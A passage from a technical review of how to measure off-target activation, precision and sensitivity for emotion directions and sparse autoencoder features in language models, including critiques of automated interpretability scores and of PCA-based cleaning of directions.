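Precision always increases with $t$, but this result depends on the far ends of the two curves, where a few unusual tokens can outnumber all the others. The table uses a base rate of 2% and a gap of 2.08, the median that Hollowell measured in Gemma 2 27B. The last column adds the invented assumption that readings for 0.1% of the non-emotional tokens spread four times as widely.

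| Reading, in standard deviations | Precision with normal curves | Precision with 0.1% unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 55% | 54% |
| 4 | 91% | 87% |
| 5 | 99% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 10% |

With the unusual tokens included, precision peaks at an activation strength of around 4 and then falls sharply. In a corpus of 25 million tokens, the 20 highest readings would almost certainly all be wrong, even though readings near 4 would usually be right.

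Hollowell's activation peaks on digits, punctuation and whitespace suggest that precision measured by token may not keep rising with activation strength. Precision measured by passage might, because many of those peaks lie in passages that do express the emotion.

The strongest readings also distinguish poorly between related emotions. For example, many fear-related directions activate most strongly on the same passages about a racing heart. Such a passage is a correct result for "terrified" but perhaps not for "on edge". So the top band could have high precision for fear in general but lower precision than the bands below it for a particular kind of fear.

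Hollowell correlated the readings for every pair of emotions across the 831,703 tokens of the top-ranked documents, and compared these correlations with the cosine similarities of the directions. The two sets of numbers agreed at 0.907. When Hollowell left out every token on which any emotion was above its own 99th percentile, the agreement fell only to 0.894, so the pattern doesn't depend on the extreme readings. But this isn't evidence of precision. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two readings would equal the cosine similarity of their directions, whatever the text was about. Some agreement is therefore expected even for directions that have nothing to do with emotion.

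#### Why directions and features may differ

Substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation into the projection shows where an emotion reading comes from:

$$r_e(x) \approx b^{\mathrm{dec}} \cdot u_e + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\big(W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \cdot u_e\big)$$

Every active feature contributes to the reading unless it is exactly perpendicular to the emotion direction $u_e$. If features have unit length, a name-placeholder feature with a strength of 100 and a cosine of 0.1 to the "joyful" direction adds 10 to the reading, as much as a joy feature with a strength of 10 that points exactly along that direction. A very strong reading can therefore come from a strongly active feature that is only slightly aligned with the emotion direction.

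Training discourages sparse features from activating strongly on unrelated text. If a joy feature were strongly active on an unrelated placeholder, it would add a large wrong vector to the reconstruction, and training penalizes that error heavily. Small wrong activations are penalized less, so they are more likely to remain after training. This would explain why features are least precise when they activate weakly. By contrast, no step in building an emotion direction penalizes a high reading on a stray digit.

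This protection is incomplete because a feature's activation also starts as a dot product with the whole activation vector, so unusual text can still produce false activations. Precision therefore needs to be checked at different activation strengths for both features and directions. For a direction, researchers could sample tokens with z-scores of 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and above 5, and label both the token and the surrounding passage. Repeating this with cosine similarity would show whether long activation vectors cause any drop in precision at the highest z-scores. Hollowell published no labels by strength, so it is still unknown how precision changes with activation strength for emotion directions.

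### What the selection of emotion features leaves unchecked

For emotion features, the weak end is the likelier problem, and the usual selection methods don't examine it. Shu and colleagues have one of the most careful methods. They put each text into a prompt that ends with "the emotion implied is:" and recorded the features at the final token, just before the model names an emotion. Then they narrowed the features down:

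1. They dropped features that were active on less than 1% of the dataset, or about 99 texts.
2. For each emotion, they kept the features whose average activation on its texts was in the top 10%.
3. They set each remaining feature to zero and measured the change in the model's score for each of the six emotions.
4. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions.
5. They removed the strongest of these together in groups of up to 30, and kept the smallest group at which the effect leveled off.

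Step 4 uses entropy. If $p_e$ is the share of a feature's total effect that falls on emotion $e$, its normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_e \ln p_e$$

Scores range from 0, for a feature that affects only one emotion, to 1, for a feature that affects all six equally. A feature with 80% of its effect on fear and 4% on each of the other emotions scores 0.46. Shu and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores and kept the features in the lower group. The whole procedure left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion.

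This is good evidence that the features affect the model's answer, but no step measures precision at different strengths. The average in step 2 also doesn't distinguish strong activation from frequent activation. A feature active on 5% of the fear texts at strength 40 has the same average, 2, as one active on all of them at strength 2. The prompt also assumes there is an emotion to name, so a selected "fear" feature might represent the answer "fear" and behave differently in the middle of a news report.

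In a later experiment, Shu and colleagues multiplied the selected features by factors from 1.2 to 16 to improve the model's recognition of disgust and surprise. Amplifying the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust, which combines precision and sensitivity, from about 0.4 to 0.6 and hardly changed recognition of most other emotions. Amplifying the surprise features made recognition worse for nearly all emotions. On some texts with other labels, the surprise features were already weakly active alongside stronger features for the correct emotion, and amplification made "surprise" outrank the correct emotion.

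Those weak activations were off-target according to the texts' labels. Some may still have been correct, because each text has only one label and a joyful event can also be surprising. In the unmodified model they were often harmless, since the features for the correct emotion were stronger. A monitor that flags any nonzero "surprise" activation would flag them all, because it doesn't compare features. To measure how often weak activations occur on non-emotional text, researchers could run the selected features over neutral passages, with and without the question about emotion at the end, and label a sample from each band of activation strength.

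## Scoring interpretations automatically and checking the score

Labeling samples from every activation band by hand takes hours per feature, and a dictionary can contain a million features, so researchers usually give this work to language models. One model, the explainer, writes an interpretation of a feature from texts that activate it. A second model, the judge, decides which new texts fit the interpretation, and the score depends on how well these decisions match the feature's activations. Papers use these scores to compare features and dictionaries, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the activations are off-target. To find the off-target share, researchers have to break the score into its components.

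### How the pipeline works

Many studies use the open-source pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The steps were:

1. Run a language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, and save the activations.
2. For each feature, draw 40 texts of 32 tokens on which it is active. Mark the activating tokens and list their strengths after each text.
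3. Have Llama 3.1 70B write a short interpretation of what these texts have in common.
4. Draw 100 more texts on which the feature is active, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 on which it is inactive.
5. Give a judge the interpretation and the new texts, and compare its answers with the activations.

Rare features drop out at the second step. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer activated at most 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. A feature for an uncommon emotion could easily be among them, and scoring it would require more text, or text chosen to contain that emotion.

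The third step causes a bigger problem for measuring off-target activation, because the explainer fits the interpretation to the activations. Suppose a "fear" feature activates on frightened characters and on accident reports. An explainer given both may write "fear, danger or accidents", and the feature will then score well even if half of its activations are on text without fear. The score is correct, since the interpretation describes the activations, but it doesn't show how often the feature activates on text without fear. Measuring that requires giving the judge the claim that the researchers fixed in advance, such as "somebody in this text feels fear".

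### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first widely used score was simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test interpretations of neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 an interpretation and a text, and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ the prediction, and the bars mark averages over all tokens of all test texts, the score is the correlation

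$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Adding a constant to all predictions, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged, so a simulation score can't be converted into a rate of wrong activations.

Simulation scoring can also reward interpretations that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the interpretation says only "the word stop", a simulator that predicts activation on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. The usual test texts make this worse. To save money, researchers mixed the texts with the strongest activations with only a few random ones, and random texts seldom contain "stop" in another context.

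Detection and fuzzing replace the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole text fits the interpretation. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit it. In EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing, the examples that didn't fit were activating texts with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens.

| Method | The judge's task | Usual score |
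|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | Correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | Decide whether the text fits the interpretation | Accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the interpretation | Accuracy or AUC |

Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection, and the three scores are on different scales. Paulo and colleagues later compared autoencoders with transcoders and reported average scores for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B of 80.5% for fuzzing, 75.8% for detection and 0.35 for simulation.

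In the original study, Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 interpretations fitted a total of 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing had the highest correlation, but it is risky for emotions. If a model stores a character's fear at a comma or a name, a judge that sees only that token marked will probably reject the match, even though the passage expresses fear. Detection avoids this problem because the judge considers the whole passage.

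### Which share measures off-target activation

A detection test sorts every text into one of four cells:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the interpretation** | $a$: correct activation | $c$: missed case, or an interpretation that is too broad |
| **Text doesn't fit** | $b$: off-target activation | $d$: correctly inactive |

Each score uses these cells differently.

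| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Share of activating texts that fit, $a/(a+b)$ | The feature's precision |
| Share of inactive texts that don't fit, $d/(c+d)$ | How rarely the interpretation fits text without activation |
| Detection accuracy on equal numbers of both | The average of these two shares |
| Fuzzing accuracy on equal numbers of both | The same average, for marked tokens instead of whole texts |
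| Simulation | How well predicted and true strengths correlate, with no separate estimate of any cell |

Only the first share measures off-target activation. If 70% of the activating texts fit, the other 30% are off-target. (When the sample takes equal numbers from each band, the share needs the same weighting by band as before.)

EleutherAI treats the interpretation as the classifier and the activation as the truth, so $a/(a+b)$ is the interpretation's recall, or sensitivity. The same number is the feature's precision if the activation is treated as the classifier and the interpretation as the truth.

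Detection accuracy hides the difference between the two kinds of error. Here are two invented features, each tested on 50 activating and 50 inactive texts:

| | Activating texts that fit | Inactive texts that don't fit | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Feature B | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 80% | 0.75 |

None of feature A's activations are off-target, while 40% of feature B's are. The last column uses a formula from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). With $r^+$ for the share of activating texts that fit and $r^-$ for the share of inactive texts that don't, it is

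$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

This formula is better than accuracy at penalizing an interpretation that fits everything, which scores 0 instead of 50%. But it treats $r^+$ and $r^-$ alike, so it can't distinguish A from B either.

The score in SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has the same limitation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the "average precision" of the judge's predictions, but its formula is for accuracy, the share of texts the judge gets right.

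A published accuracy sets a lower limit on precision. On a balanced test, precision equals twice the accuracy, minus one, plus the share of inactive texts that fit the interpretation. For Gemma 2 2B, the accuracy of 75.8% gives a precision of 51.6% plus an unknown share between 0 and 48.4%, so average precision could be anywhere from 52% to 100%. Studies could remove this uncertainty without further measurement by reporting separately the shares of active and inactive texts that fit.

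### Activating texts from the top of the range

If the explainer and the judge are given only the strongest activations, the score applies only to those. Paulo and colleagues compared interpretations written from the top texts with interpretations written from the whole range. Those written from the top texts were concise and better at excluding inactive texts, but they fitted fewer of the activating texts. The gap was widest in the lower deciles, which a test on top texts alone would not have covered.

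The remedy is to sample all activation deciles both when writing the interpretation and when testing it. However, Paulo and colleagues found that interpretations written from the whole range are sometimes too broad to be informative. For example, an explainer given passages about frightened characters, accident reports and a few unrelated texts may produce "emotional or dramatic language". Researchers who fix the interpretation in advance avoid this problem because they need the whole range only for testing.

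### Random negatives and vague labels

Activating texts easily fit an interpretation as broad as "emotional language", so it can make a feature look precise. Testing the interpretation on inactive texts, or negatives, should reveal this problem. Random negatives often don't, because most random web text is about products, sports results and software, which even a vague interpretation excludes.

Suppose a feature activates on 100 texts, of which 55 express fear, 25 express another emotion and 20 express none. A judge without errors tests two interpretations (the figures are invented):

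| | "Somebody feels fear" | "Emotional language" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts that fit | 55% | 80% |
| Random inactive texts that fit | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy with random negatives | 77% | 85% |
| Inactive texts about anger or grief that fit | 2% | 95% |
| Accuracy with these as negatives | 77% | 43% |

The vague interpretation scores best when the negatives are random, but worse than guessing when they are about other emotions. Better negatives help show whether an interpretation is specific enough for its precision to be informative. They don't improve the estimate of precision itself, because the 55% in the first row doesn't depend on the negatives.

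*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposes using negative examples that resemble the activating sentences but leave the feature inactive. The paper reports that existing interpretations tend to be too broad, and that these similar sentences are more effective at showing when an interpretation is wrong.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on about 100 random features from each of eight language models. They tested the interpretations on random negatives and on harder ones, which were texts where the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. With Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the judge, the average AUC was 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.83 to 0.68, losing about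 half of its margin over guessing.

The feature may cause part of this drop. If a "fear" feature is inactive on a text about a frightened child, the judge will correctly classify the text as fitting the interpretation, and the test will count this as an error. Someone has to read such cases to learn whether the interpretation is too broad or the feature failed to activate on real fear.

#### Finding vague labels

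Several other checks can expose a vague interpretation:

- **Compare it with the labels of other features.** McCann (2026) calls it "descriptive collision" when many distinct features admit the same interpretation. If twenty features all carry the label "expressions of negative emotion", the label can't say what distinguishes any of them.
- **Give the judge stricter instructions.** A filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the judge that similar topics are not enough, and to be conservative about words like "things" and "descriptions" and about broad lists. It also requires the evidence to be close to the marked words. That last rule suits most features but could hurt emotion features, because a passage may convey fear several sentences before the reading peaks.
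- **Write new texts from the interpretation.** In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing label described a feature as responding to web development instructions. Texts generated from this label didn't activate the feature at all. Texts generated from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

In the same study, one feature's existing label was "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to match that label failed to activate it. The feature actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone collecting emotion features could easily have found it by searching for features that activate on words about hatred.

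### Judges that react to danger words

A judge can make the same mistake as the feature. If an "afraid" feature activates on "The hazard ratio was 1.2" and the judge also treats "hazard" as a sign of fear, the off-target activation counts as correct. Shared errors do more harm than random ones because they hide the cases the test is supposed to find.

The crossed sentences that test a feature for trigger words can also test the judge, since their labels are already known. Researchers can make the error less likely by instructing the judge to name the person who feels fear and quote the words that show it, and by counting the text as a match only if the judge can do both. Judging one text at a time may also help. EleutherAI's detection test shows the judge five texts together, and an accident report may look like the one about fear if the other four are recipes.

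#### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once the judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Let $P$ be the true share of activating texts that fit, $t$ the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of false matches that it accepts. The share it accepts overall is

$$s = tP + f(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge accepts 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones, and it accepts 20% of a feature's activating texts, then

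$$P = \frac{0.20 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 12.5\%$$

The observed 20% overstates precision because, when most activations are off-target, the judge has many chances to accept one wrongly. When precision is high, the observed share understates it. A feature with a true precision of 100% would have an observed share of 90%.

Correcting for the judge's errors adds uncertainty. With 200 activating texts and known error rates, the 95% interval around 12.5% runs from about 6% to 19%. If the researchers estimated the error rates from 100 true and 100 false matches, the interval widens to about 3% to 22%.

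Measuring $f$ on the wrong texts is a larger danger. Suppose the judge accepts as fearful 90% of true matches, 60% of all texts that activate the "afraid" feature, and 5% of neutral passages. Suppose it also accepts 40% of the activating texts without fear, because many of them contain danger words. Setting $f$ to 5% gives an estimated precision of 65%, but the correct estimate is 40%, obtained by setting $f$ to 40%. Hand-labeling a sample of the activating texts avoids this error.

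### Scores that don't depend on the interpretation

Even a good score may be weak evidence that an interpretation is right, because the way a pipeline builds its test can reveal the answers. Chen (2026) measured this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using simple rules that ignore both the text and the interpretation.

Chen took fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their interpretations, and reconstructed which tokens the software had marked. Inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9, because the software used different rules for the two. A rule based only on the number of marks was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models given the interpretations. Using this rule requires knowing in advance how many marks the inactive texts get. A rule without that information was still 90.2%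 accurate on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

Simulation scores have similar problems. In 91% of Neuronpedia's activating examples, the activation peaks on the middle token, because the software cuts each text around the peak. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73. In the files that OpenAI released for the original simulation method, the five strongest texts come first. For 400 neurons, a rule based only on this order scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

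These results show that the level of a score is not enough evidence for an interpretation. They don't show that language models exploit the cues, since removing the marking cues left the score of the Llama judge that Chen checked about the same. Chen also did not find that published rankings are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the level of a score alone. Its fully trained dictionaries had an automated interpretability score of 0.90, and its random baselines had 0.87.

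Chen recommends reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the interpretation, and repeating the test with interpretations shuffled between features. When Chen cut the texts at random positions, so that the peak could be anywhere, one judge's average simulation score was 0.331 with the real interpretations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the real interpretations did matter in this test.

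For a feature labeled as fear, the shuffled test could have the judge check whether the activating texts express pride instead. If the judge accepts 15% of them for pride and 60% for fear, most of the 60% isn't due to a general tendency to accept labels. The 15% isn't a suitable value for $f$ in the correction, though, because the judge is more likely to mistake text about danger for fear than for pride.

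#### Scores for a single feature

Scores also vary with the choice of test texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of about 250 features per experiment while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

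where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia 160M | Detection, Apertus 8B | Purity, Pythia 160M | Purity, Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
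| The explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| The wording of the interpretation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Purity is the closest of van der Ben and colleagues' scores to precision, because it measures whether a feature's high activations are exclusive to the concept. It is also among the least stable, because a new sample of texts reorders the features more or less at random. Fuzzing was unstable even when they only reworded the interpretation, with ICCs of just 0.24 and 0.27.

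A low ICC can also mean that the features hardly differ in quality, so it doesn't prove that each score is badly wrong. Average scores were also steady, with mean detection on Pythia between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Automated scores can therefore describe a large group of features fairly well, but a claim about one "fear" feature needs a larger sample. If 40 of 50 activating texts fit the label, the 95% interval for precision is 67% to 89%, even with a perfect judge.

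### Testing sensitivity with generated texts

Detection is poorly suited to measuring how much of an emotion a feature misses. If $q$ is the share of all texts on which the feature is active, $P$ its precision and $m$ the share of inactive texts that fit, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{qP}{qP + (1-q)\,m}$$

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of texts, 80% of those texts fit the interpretation, and 1% of the inactive texts also fit. Its detection accuracy is 89.5%, but its sensitivity is only 7%. The sensitivity figure depends almost entirely on that 1%, which would be a single text in a sample of 100 inactive texts and could be a mistake by the judge.

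Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by generating new texts that should activate the feature. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating excerpts and had it write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They left interpretations out of the prompt because including one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this happened because automatic interpretations are sometimes too general.

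They tried the method on a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were common enough to test and activated reliably on shortened excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity, but a high interpretability score didn't guarantee it. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most five of ten new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most two. Chance can't explain this, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 90% would activate on at most five of ten texts only about once in 600 tests.

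The generated texts could have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 that had failed to activate the feature with real activating texts, without telling them which were which. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Tian and colleagues describe a "math" feature that stays inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. A "fear" feature could similarly fail to activate on stage fright or a fear of heights if the dictionary has separate features for them. The filter Tian and colleagues use may also exclude many emotion features, because it keeps only those that still activate when the excerpt is cut to ten tokens on either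 side. If the text that conveys fear is in an earlier paragraph, the shortened excerpt may not activate the feature.

The method measures sensitivity to whatever the excerpts have in common. If a "fear" feature's excerpts are all about racing hearts, the new texts will be too, and the feature can score 100% while missing every character who is quietly afraid. To measure sensitivity to fear itself, researchers need fearful texts from another source, such as Keeman's vignettes. They can also test for off-target activation by prompting for texts that describe a racing heart without fear, such as a runner's. The share of these texts that activates the feature is a false positive rate for that kind of text, but not for ordinary documents.

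### Scoring an "afraid" direction

The same scoring and checking can be done with an emotion direction if "active" means above a fixed threshold. No explainer is needed because the direction already has a name. It also makes sense to judge whole passages instead of marked words.

In an invented example, researchers measure an "afraid" direction on 100,000 passages of 100 tokens each, and 2,000 passages score above the threshold. They give a judge the claim "somebody in this passage feels fear" and the earlier text of each document, but don't tell it which passages scored high.

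**Above the threshold.** The judge reads a random 400 of the 2,000 passages and accepts 220 (55%). People then label 100 of the accepted passages and 100 of the rejected ones. They find fear in 70 of the accepted passages and 5 of the rejected ones. Precision is

$$P = 0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.05 \approx 41\%$$

with a 95% interval of about 35% to 47%. This calculation corrects for the judge's errors without a separate estimate of $t$ and $f$. About 815 of the 2,000 passages express fear, and the other 1,185 are off-target activations.

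The judge reads 2,000 of the 98,000 passages below the threshold and accepts 60 (3%). People label all 60 and find fear in 18, so the direction misses about 882 fearful passages in the whole corpus. They also label 200 of the passages the judge rejected and find no fear.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 815 / 2,000 | 41% |
| False positive rate | 1,185 / (100,000 − 815 − 882) | 1.2% |
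| Sensitivity | 815 / (815 + 882) | 48% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers above and below, using the judge alone | (55% + 97%) / 2 | 76% |

The last row gives the score a standard detection test would report. It is about the same as the average for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, and it does not show that 59% of the passages above the threshold are off-target.

As in any sweep, the sensitivity estimate is less reliable than the false positive rate estimate. Even if a check of 200 rejected passages finds no fear, up to 1.5% of all rejected passages could still express it, which would add about 1,400 missed passages. Sensitivity would then be 26%, while the false positive rate would still be 1.2%.

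Before relying on the result, the researchers should run the same procedure on a few random directions, setting each threshold so that it also selects 2,000 passages. About 1.7% of this corpus expresses fear, so a random direction's precision should be close to that. If it is 20%, long activation vectors or a quirk of the corpus may be producing part of the "afraid" direction's 41% precision.

The judge saves little work above the threshold. With its help, the margin on precision was 6.2 percentage points either way, compared with about 6.8 if the researchers had hand-labeled a random 200 of those passages. The judge is more useful below the threshold, where fear is rare. It narrowed 2,000 passages to 60 likely matches, so people had to label only 260 passages instead of all 2,000.

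## Reducing off-target activation and checking what is lost

In the last example, 59% of the passages above the "afraid" threshold contained no fear. Researchers who find a rate like that can clean the direction, raise its threshold, or rebuild it with better comparison texts. Each change can also make the direction miss real fear, so the researchers have to measure sensitivity again.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

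Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings on their raw directions. Their remedy has become the standard one:

1. Run the model on a set of neutral texts and save the activations.
2. Find the principal components of these activations, and rank them by how much of the variance each explains.
3. Keep the smallest number of top components that together explain at least 50% of the variance.
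4. Subtract from each emotion direction its projection onto these components.

If $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the components, each of unit length, the cleaned direction is

$$\tilde{v}_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

It is perpendicular to all $K$ components, so nothing that happens along them can change the reading.

Here is an invented example with two coordinates. Across neutral texts, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 6 (perhaps it follows sentence length) and the second has one of 2. The variances are 36 and 4, so the first component is $(1, 0)$ and explains 90%. Suppose fearful text differs from neutral text by $(3, 4)$ on average, and that this is also the "afraid" direction. Cleaning gives

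$$\tilde{v} = (3, 4) - \big[(3, 4)\cdot(1, 0)\big]\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$$

| | Rise in the reading on fearful text | Standard deviation on neutral text | Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | 5 | 3.9 | 15% |
| **Cleaned** | 4 | 2 | 37% |

The cleaned direction responds less to fear, but neutral text disturbs it much less. (The last column assumes normal curves, with the threshold reset after cleaning.)

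Cleaning doesn't always help. If the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 2.5, it would still explain 61% of the variance, so the 50% rule would remove it. Sensitivity would then fall from 48% to 37%, because the first coordinate carried useful information about fear and little noise. The rule selects components only by how much they vary in neutral text, regardless of how much information about emotion they carry.

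The larger limitation is that cleaning can miss triggers that are rare in the neutral set. If a kind of vocabulary appears in a share $q$ of the neutral texts and moves the activation by $\delta$, it adds a variance of $q(1-q)\,\delta^2$. Hollowell generated five neutral dialogues for each of the 100 story topics, so a topic like eviction accounts for 1% of them. With $\delta = 6$ along a third coordinate, that topic adds a variance of about 0.36, compared with 40 for the other two coordinates together, and the rule would stop before reaching the third coordinate. Even if half the dialogues contained danger words, the variance would be 9, and the first component would still explain more than 50% by itself. Cleaning is therefore suited to variation that runs through all neutral text, such as length or formatting, and can't be expected to stop an "afraid" direction from responding to "hazard".

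### What cleaning has achieved

Sofroniew and colleagues report that cleaning reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, and that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw directions. They give no figures and expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

In Gemma 2 27B, cleaning removed 18% of the variance of Hollowell's directions. The first principal component's correlation with human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the second's correlation with ratings of agitation rose from 0.62 to 0.67. These gains are small, and they provide little evidence about how often the directions activate on a patent. Even the cleaned directions often peaked on digits and punctuation. Hollowell doesn't report how often the raw ones did, so we can't tell whether cleaning made these peaks less common.

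Cleaning a direction can also lose information. Hollowell's later study built directions from the fixed token vectors that six Gemma 2 models use before any layer runs, and compared the raw directions with cleaned versions.

| Model (base version) | Pleasantness, raw | Pleasantness, cleaned | Agitation, raw | Agitation, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 9B | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
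| 27B | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The correlation with agitation fell in all six models. Hollowell thinks the removed components mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure this. Agitated stories may well have shorter sentences and more exclamation marks, in which case removing formatting would remove some agitation too. The drop could also mean that agitation moved from the second component to the third, since each correlation uses only one component.

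#### Raw and cleaned directions on Reddit comments

Khan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using 12,810 neutral Reddit comments to clean their eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models.

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, each emotion against the other seven | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine similarity with a sentiment direction, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
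| Accuracy at predicting sentiment, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy at predicting sentiment, movie reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

The AUC is averaged over all layers. For the second row, Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the four negative emotion directions from the average of the four positive ones. They then compared the result with a direction built from positive and negative tweets.

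Cleaning greatly improved the separate directions but slightly lowered the accuracy of classifiers that combined all eight readings. Of the 872 movie reviews, the combined classifier got one fewer right for the smaller model and eight fewer for the larger. Cleaning may therefore have removed some sentiment information, but not much.

The two results probably have the same cause. At the layers that Khan and colleagues chose, a single component explained more than 99% of the variance in neutral comments, so the 50% rule removed only that component. A raw reading on one direction includes this component's contribution. A classifier with eight readings can weight them so that the component cancels out, so it gains nothing from having the component removed beforehand.

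This also shows that the rule removed very little. Any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed the same single component at those layers. The other components together explain less than 1% of the variance, and they could easily include danger vocabulary.

A few coordinates can dominate readings in larger models too. Hollowell used raw emotion directions from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to measure emotion in neutral dialogues, in both the tuned and the base version. After Hollowell subtracted each version's average activation, the two versions' readings correlated at −0.12. Leaving out the 21 coordinates (of 3,584) that varied most between dialogues raised the correlation to 0.96.

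#### Smaller neutral sets

*Reading Between The Lines* used 250 neutral stories to clean its emotion directions. On held-out stories, the correct emotion then ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 for guessing. This shows that the cleaned directions work, but the paper gives no figure for the raw directions, so we can't tell whether cleaning improved them. van der Ben and colleagues used only 40 neutral stories and also didn't compare cleaned directions with raw ones. Forty texts can supply at most 39 components in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a trigger found in 1% of neutral texts would probably not appear in any of the 40.

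Cleaning with larger sets of neutral text may give fairly stable results. Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues 500 times, repeating the cleaning each time to find the layer at which the typical emotion direction starts to promote its own word. In the 27B models, it was layer 23 every time. But the samples were all neutral dialogues, and cleaning with manuals or news reports could give a different layer.

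A search found no study that reports an emotion direction's false positive rate on neutral text before and after cleaning. Khan and colleagues come closest, but their AUC measures how well emotions can be told apart from each other. The best evidence so far suggests that cleaning helps distinguish fear from joy, but its effect on distinguishing fear from neutral text is still untested.

### Higher thresholds and hard negatives

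Raising the threshold reduces every kind of false positive without requiring a new direction, but it also discards correct readings that are weak. It is usually the only one of the three options available for a sparse autoencoder feature, because the other two change a direction that the autoencoder has already learned.

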